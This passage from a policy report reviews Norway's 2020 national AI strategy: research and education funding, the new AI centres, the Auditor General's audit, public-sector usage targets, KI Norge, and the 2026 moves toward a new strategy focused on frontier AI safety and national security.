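These numbers are rough because official statistics did not identify AI students. The ministry asked the institutions to count them, and each may have used its own definition of an "AI profile". Some people also appear twice, first as bachelor's and later as master's graduates. The government promised to establish a proper knowledge base on AI places and graduates. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether the 350 places produced more specialists or universities had merely relabelled existing courses. I have not checked what happened to the places or the knowledge base.

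### Research money before and after 2020

Norway had no separate AI research programme in 2020. Researchers competed for money from the Research Council's general ICT schemes, where projects that combined good AI research with advanced applications did well. By a 2019 calculation, the council was giving almost NOK 400 million to AI, robotics and big data, over 40 per cent of its ICT funding. The total for 2015–2019 was about NOK 1.3 billion, including almost NOK 400 million for research infrastructure and over NOK 240 million for innovation projects in industry. Spending on AI alone must have been lower, since the category includes a good deal of ordinary data management.

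The government promised to strengthen basic ICT research and finish a planned increase in technology funding. It wanted to concentrate AI research in strong groups through the Research Council's existing schemes for centres of excellence and centres for research-based innovation. Most of the innovation centres already did some AI work. This cautious approach built on proven groups but set aside no money specifically for AI.

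The government looked to private donors to fund a larger research programme, modelled on the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) in Sweden. A Wallenberg family foundation had given WASP a budget of SEK 3 billion up to 2026 to train at least 400 new PhDs, at least 100 of them in industry. The nearest Norwegian equivalent was the Norwegian Open AI Lab at NTNU, which began with about NOK 50 million from Telenor and later attracted the bank DNB, Equinor and others. The state added 25 per cent to gifts of at least NOK 3 million for long-term basic research, which helps universities but is unlikely to attract donations as large as WASP's. The government also promised to "take an initiative" for research cooperation with the private sector, inspired by WASP. I have not checked whether it did.

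The large sum that did arrive came from the state, under a different government. In summer 2023 Jonas Gahr Støre's government set aside at least NOK 1 billion over five years for research on AI, digital security and the social effects of digital technology. The Research Council (Forskningsrådet) decided to spend NOK 850 million of it on four to six interdisciplinary centres (*Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens*, Forskningsrådet, 2024). Research groups submitted 122 outlines (*Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden*, Forskningsrådet, 2024) and then 50 full applications. The council chose six centres, to start in 2025. The Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* lists their subjects and leading institutions.

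| Centre | Led from | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of Human Learning | University of Bergen, NTNU | how people and machines can learn together, in schools and at work |
| Trustworthy AI | University of Oslo | more accurate, interpretable and fair systems |
| AI & Creativity | University of Oslo | AI in the arts, including copyright |
| Embodied AI | NTNU | AI that works across different kinds of robot |
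| Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI | Simula | energy use, safety and robustness of models |
| AI for Decisions | NTNU, SINTEF | decision support in industry and infrastructure |

Each of the six centres can receive up to NOK 200 million over five years, or NOK 1.2 billion in total. The original budget was NOK 850 million, an average of about NOK 140 million per centre, so either the council found more money or the centres will get less than the maximum.

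Part of the rest of the billion went to training. By 2025 the council had awarded NOK 62 million to 25 industrial PhD projects and five in the public sector, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Sweden's WASP offers the same kind of training, but its minimum number of industrial PhDs is four times Norway's 25.

A billion kroner over five years is NOK 200 million a year, about half of what the council was already spending on AI, robotics and big data in 2019. This is a substantial increase if the council did not cut its other AI funding to make room for it. For 2025, the council counted over 600 active AI projects, with planned spending of NOK 1 billion that year. That is more than double the 2019 figure, but the real growth may be smaller because the 2025 figure includes projects with EU funding and uses different subject categories.

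### Computing power

In 2020 researchers could use national supercomputers, which the state-owned company UNINETT Sigma2 bought and ran, or rent capacity from commercial clouds. Neither was enough for the largest jobs, in fields such as astrophysics and marine research. The biggest international centres had up to 100 times Norway's national capacity. The government promised to consider staying in the European partnership EuroHPC and to attract more data centres to Norway, but it did not promise a larger national machine. Norwegian research groups can use a foreign company's data centre only if they can pay for time on it.

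Researchers kept asking for more computing capacity. Svendsen (2025), in *AI for Ocean and Health*, quotes Anne Kjersti Fahlvik telling NorwAI, an AI research centre at NTNU, that the centre had been clear about Norway's need for "heavy computing capacity". In November 2026, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed to cooperate more closely in areas including computing power (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The statement does not itself add any capacity. How much national capacity has grown since 2020 was not checked for this report.

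### Eight promises and their outcomes

In this table, "unknown" means that the outcome is unchecked.

| Promise in 2020 | Status | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present a white paper on the data economy | Done | Approved in March 2021 | Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation |
| Facilitate language resources in Norwegian and Sami | Partly done | Bokmål and Nynorsk models in 2026, but no Sami in that launch | Digi.no |
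| Establish a health analysis platform | Dropped | Paused in 2021; order to wind it up in 2023 | Direktoratet for e-helse |
| Offer Elements of AI in Norwegian and start the #AIChallenge | Done | 12,602 sign-ups by early 2022 | NTNU |
| Strengthen basic ICT research | Partly done | Six AI centres from 2025, with much applied and social research | Research Council of Norway |
| Encourage private research cooperation inspired by WASP | Unknown | – | Promise: Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation |
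| Establish a knowledge base on AI study places and graduates | Unknown | – | Promise: Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation |
| Consider further participation in EuroHPC | Unknown | – | Promise: Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation |

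## How was the strategy received and evaluated, and why is it being replaced?

Early support came from organisations that knew the field well but had a stake in the strategy. The Data Protection Authority welcomed the privacy safeguards on the day of the launch, when the government had just promised it a sandbox to run. Telenor, which also supported the strategy, had hosted Astrup four days earlier and helped to fund the AI lab at NTNU.

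The strategy's most obvious weakness was that it had no investment plan and no programme on the scale of Sweden's privately funded WASP. Norwegian companies could instead use general schemes such as SkatteFUNN, a tax deduction for research and development in any field. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a company usually knows better than a ministry whether its next project needs machine learning, and a separate AI fund tempts applicants to relabel ordinary software as AI. The drawback is that nobody decides how much of the money goes to AI, which makes it hard to tell whether a strategy has increased that amount.

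### The Conservatives ask for more policy

By autumn 2023 Solberg's Conservative Party (Høyre) was in opposition and ChatGPT had been available for almost a year. In *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* ("the next step for artificial intelligence"), the party pointed out that its 2020 strategy was still the only one a Norwegian government had presented. It saw a great need for more policy and set out its own, after three days of hearings and advice from an expert committee led by Paul Chaffey, a former state secretary. At the time, only 0.4 per cent of public bodies and 5 per cent of companies said they used AI to a large extent.

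The party was willing to revise its own government's work. It acknowledged criticism that the 2020 definition of AI was too broad and even covered systems that were not machines. It chose a new definition limited to machine-based systems, but did not want it to be too narrow. It also proposed five ethical principles, three years after Solberg's government had adopted seven. The five came from Oxford researchers who wanted to harmonise the many competing lists. They were responding to some experts' fear that organisations would simply pick the principles that suited them, a risk that a second Norwegian list would have done little to reduce.

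Høyre proposed more on enforcement. It wanted people to be able to appeal to a human when an automated decision by a public authority affected them significantly. It also proposed an independent council that would advise on AI, as the Biotechnology Council does on biotechnology, and might later regulate algorithms. For uses where a mistake could kill or seriously injure people, Høyre wanted to look into an approval scheme like the one for medicines. An independent third party would test the system before release, and the company would then have limited liability. In 2020 the government had only expected existing authorities to supervise AI in their own fields.

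### How Norway compared with other countries

The OECD, which compares the policies of its mostly wealthy member countries, judged the Norwegian approach more kindly. In its 2023 index of digital government, Norway scored 55 per cent on AI in the public sector, one point above the average. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* praised the strategy for setting out what AI development needs, and thought that the broad consultation in 2019 had given it more legitimacy. Norway also did very well on some kinds of oversight and advice:

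| Type of oversight or advice | Norway | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural guidance, such as guidelines and codes of conduct | 100% | 55% |
| Ethical oversight | 100% | 45% |
| Training and awareness | 100% | 42% |
| Regulatory oversight and enforcement | 100% | 42% |
| Audits by the national audit office | 100% | 6% |
| Technical guidance, such as toolkits and standards | 0% | 39% |
| Reporting frameworks, such as impact assessments for algorithms | 0% | 15% |
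| Internal auditing | 0% | 9% |

Norway scores either 0 or 100 on every line, so the figures probably record whether an arrangement exists rather than how well it works. They still show that Norway had plenty of outside supervisors but few arrangements that would make an agency check its own systems. This fits the government's 2020 decision to adopt the European expert group's principles without its checklist.

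The OECD also examined a list of public AI projects that the Digitalisation Agency and the research network NORA had compiled by March 2023. It contained 178 projects from 58 organisations, nearly a third of them in health. The list gave no status for 139 projects, so a reader could not tell whether an agency was using the system, still developing it or had dropped it. The OECD wanted stronger central monitoring and suggested a public register of algorithms like the Dutch one.

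*Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector in Norway* (February 2024) suggests that many of those projects had made little progress. The study combined a survey of 200 public organisations with 19 interviews about projects that used personal data. Few of these projects had reached production, even though the agencies were under considerable political pressure to use AI.

### The Auditor General's audit

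It is unclear whether the government carried out the evaluation that the strategy called for. Its September 2024 status table accounts for each promise, but it would take an evaluation to find out whether the promises it kept achieved much.

The most thorough outside review came the same month from the Auditor General, who examines the government's work on behalf of the Storting. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) covers 2018 to 2023. It assesses whether state agencies and wholly state-owned companies used AI to improve their services, whether they followed ethical principles, and whether the responsible ministry's coordination encouraged them to. It leaves out business, schools and most research, so it doesn't evaluate the whole strategy.

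The auditors first surveyed around 200 agencies. More than 100 people in 66 of them then answered detailed questions about close to 200 AI systems. The auditors also studied four projects closely, at the Tax Administration, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olav's Hospital in Trondheim. They chose these projects partly for their complex models and use of personal data, so they are not typical of the rest.

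Fewer than half of the agencies had developed or used AI, and fewer than one in five of the others planned to start. Among those with experience, 56 per cent had worked on only one to three projects. Even these figures make the agencies look more advanced than they were, because the auditors used the strategy's own broad definition of AI, under which a simple software bot can count. More than half of the systems used only simple models. But the auditors also left out products such as ChatGPT unless an agency had adapted them or built them into its own systems, so they missed much of what officials had begun to do with AI in 2023.

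The auditors attributed the slow progress to agencies' need for clearer law, better infrastructure and data, more expertise and good language resources in Norwegian. The government had made promises on all of these in 2020. The auditors also found that agencies followed the ethical principles to varying degrees and that coordination was inadequate. Each ministry is responsible for digitalisation in its own sector, and the National Audit Office wrote in its summary that the ministry with overall responsibility had not taken "the necessary proactive role". Abelia had already asked for clear ownership and commitments across ministries in 2019.

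The auditors' overall verdict was "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism. They measured the government's efforts against its ambition of world-class AI infrastructure, which a Storting committee had described as digitalisation-friendly laws, good language resources, fast and robust networks and sufficient computing power. None of these had a numerical target, so the auditors had to judge for themselves how far Norway fell short. Six ministries saw the report before publication, and the National Audit Office incorporated most of their comments. The Storting's scrutiny committee then took up the audit in *Innst. 50 S (2024–2025)*.

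The auditors cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon that AI could bring the public sector efficiency gains equivalent to 155,000 full-time jobs a year. Menon had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how far AI could be used in different jobs, and multiplied the answers by employment figures. In October 2025 the auditors rewrote their footnote to explain the method and its uncertainty. The estimate does not affect their findings about the agencies, but it made the possible gains look better established than they were.

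### Targets for use

By then the government had set the kind of target the 2020 strategy lacked. In May 2024 the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, told the Storting that 80 per cent of the public sector should have started using AI by 2025. The government's 2024 national digitalisation strategy also pushed public bodies to use AI. Tung later said the aim was for everyone to use AI by 2030, according to Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*.

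AI use in state bodies rose quickly. In an employer survey, 70 per cent said they used AI in their daily work, up from 34 per cent in autumn 2023, according to TU.no's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*. This is close to the target, but the target was for the whole public sector, including municipalities, and the survey covered only the state.

The figure is also hard to compare with the audit, because an agency where staff write emails with ChatGPT counts as a user in such a survey but would not have counted for the auditors. Agencies can therefore meet a target for AI use by buying chatbot licences. This would not fix problems such as unclear law and poor data, which matter most for systems that could change how an agency makes decisions.

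### KI Norge

The government also set up a national body for AI, KI Norge ("AI Norway"). Norway had previously extended the duties of existing authorities instead, an approach that the OECD described as cheaper and better suited to their expertise. KI Norge is still small, but the government wants to expand its work. For 2027, the government has proposed a budget of NOK 45.1 million for KI Norge and an increase of NOK 30 million for AI safety. KI Norge would evaluate models, partly with methods and tools from foreign research groups, and advise on their risks and which models suit which purposes.

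Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, complained that he could see what the money was for but not what should be better in Norway once it was spent. Ruud runs an AI company, PowerAI, so he has a commercial interest in how the state advises buyers, but his example is a good one. In it, a municipality wants AI to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the local rules, while another is more cautious and passes more questions to an official. The manager of the phone queue may prefer the first model, and whoever corrects the mistakes may prefer the second. KI Norge can measure how often each model gets the rules wrong, but someone still has to decide how much the errors matter.

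Ruud also suggested a job for KI Norge that would be easy to measure. If twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, one thorough test of a model's weaknesses could save the other nineteen the work. He asked whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided not to buy a system because of such advice. The question is fair because KI Norge must both get more organisations to use AI and assess the risks of AI. If its success were measured by how many organisations use AI, those ten decisions would count as failures.

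### Two reasons for a new strategy

On 14 September 2026, the consultant and commentator Haraldsen (2026) argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* that a completely new AI strategy should be the first task of Torgeir Micaelsen, who was taking over from Tung. His main complaint was that the digitalisation strategy had more or less ordered public bodies to use AI, but nobody could trace any gains. He cited the AI researcher Inga Strümke, who had written that organisations mostly don't measure their gains, and that the gains are around zero where they do.

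The lack of measured gains doesn't prove that there were none, particularly when few organisations measure them. AI models have also improved so quickly that results from even a year earlier may be a poor guide. Still, a government that wants every public body to use AI should have to show that it helps, and it has mostly published figures on use rather than benefits.

Haraldsen thought municipalities were the weakest point. They are short of money, which makes AI tempting, but few have the staff that Oslo can assign to such projects. As an example of how this can go wrong, he gave Tromsø, which used AI to prepare the background material for a new structure of schools and nurseries.

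Micaelsen announced a new strategy three weeks later, but his main reason was that the technology had become very powerful and was developing very fast. He told Jørgenrud that the most advanced models challenged security, privacy and public safety in entirely new ways. *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reported that he spoke of "security, power and control" when he asked the public for input in November. Haraldsen and Micaelsen agreed that the 2020 strategy was out of date, but a strategy written to answer one of them might not satisfy the other, since better model testing will not help a municipality find out whether its chatbot saves any time.

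### From responsible use to national security

In 2020 the government worried mostly about what a Norwegian agency or company might do with AI, such as discriminating against an applicant or collecting too much data. The concerns of autumn 2026 are largely about foreign companies' models, which Norway can neither fully inspect nor easily do without. The seven principles are of limited use here because they are instructions to whoever develops or uses a system, and a Norwegian ministry cannot give instructions to a foreign developer.

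Norway has therefore turned to other governments. In September 2026 Prime Minister Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an international call for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. Human control was also the first of the seven principles, but there it meant a person's right to have a say in a decision. Støre and Stubb were responding to a larger worry, raised by company heads, developers and researchers, that the technology itself could become hard to control, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

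Micaelsen told his Nordic and Baltic colleagues in Copenhagen on 6 November that Norway would follow up on the call when it chairs their cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. Norway's top priority as chair will be the safety of the most advanced models, often called frontier AI, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministers also declared that the region had become too dependent on a few providers of critical digital services.

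Six days later, Norway and the United Kingdom signed their statement on AI. Besides computing power, it covers cooperation between KI Norge and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. They intend to share testing methods and knowledge of the models' capabilities and risks. This may be the most useful part for a small body like KI Norge, because it could learn from tests that it cannot afford to run itself. The two countries will also look for ways to develop military AI together, which the 2020 strategy excluded. The statement, published by the Cabinet Office, creates no legal obligations and makes cooperation subject to available resources.

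At home, the ministry appointed the expert group on AI and national security on 13 November. *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026) reported that the group has eight members and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027. Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet and researcher at SimulaMet, leads it. The government will use the advice for both the AI strategy and a revision of its national security strategy, according to *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler* (Jørgenrud, 2026). If the new AI strategy appears on time, the ministry will have at most four months to incorporate the advice.

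### What people want from the new strategy

The ministry gave the public less than three weeks in November to submit written proposals, whereas organisations were still responding to Astrup's February 2019 invitation six months after he issued it. Rognsvåg (2026), in *216 innspill til ny KI-strategi*, reported on 3 December that the ministry had nevertheless received 216 submissions. Most stressed ethical and responsible use, so the ideas of 2020 still have support. Abelia again wants Norway to lead the world in fields where it already has expertise. The Data Protection Authority is asking for shared solutions and guidance on procurement and risk assessment, which suggests that the guidance available since 2020 has not been enough.

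Workers' organisations want to be involved from the planning stage. The unions Finansforbundet, Delta and NITO argue that employers should introduce AI together with employees and their representatives. Akademikerne, a confederation for graduates, wants AI to support professional judgement without replacing it. The government had already partly addressed these demands in early October, when it signed an agreement with eight organisations on how to introduce and use AI at work.

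The submissions differ more on how independent Norway can be. A working group at OsloMet thinks it is probably unrealistic for Norway to develop its own frontier models in the short term. It would rather Norway test and adapt foreign models, secure access to them through agreements, and learn to run critical systems itself. The employers' organisation Virke had gone further in October. *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling* (Dingsør and Lystad, 2026) called for a separate national strategy for digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital systems a country depends on, and for the state to use its purchasing power to build up Norwegian and European suppliers.

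Accenture Norway, a consultancy that sells AI services, considers independence from American technology unrealistic. In *KI-Norge trenger mer enn gode ambisjoner*, Sværen and two Accenture colleagues (2026) proposed that the strategy should instead set targets for Norway's room for manoeuvre, such as keeping a critical service running if a supplier drops out and being able to stop an AI agent that misbehaves. Accenture would profit from a policy of buying the best technology wherever it comes from, but an agency could test whether these targets are met, which it could not do for "world-class infrastructure".

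Several companies also want the government to measure what AI achieves instead of how much people use it. Trond Eilertsen, head of the IT company Computas, suggested to the ministry that an organisation hoping to save time with AI should decide beforehand how to use that time and check afterwards how it was used. Rognsvåg quotes similar advice from Accenture, which thinks Norway's problem is scaling AI up, not the technology.
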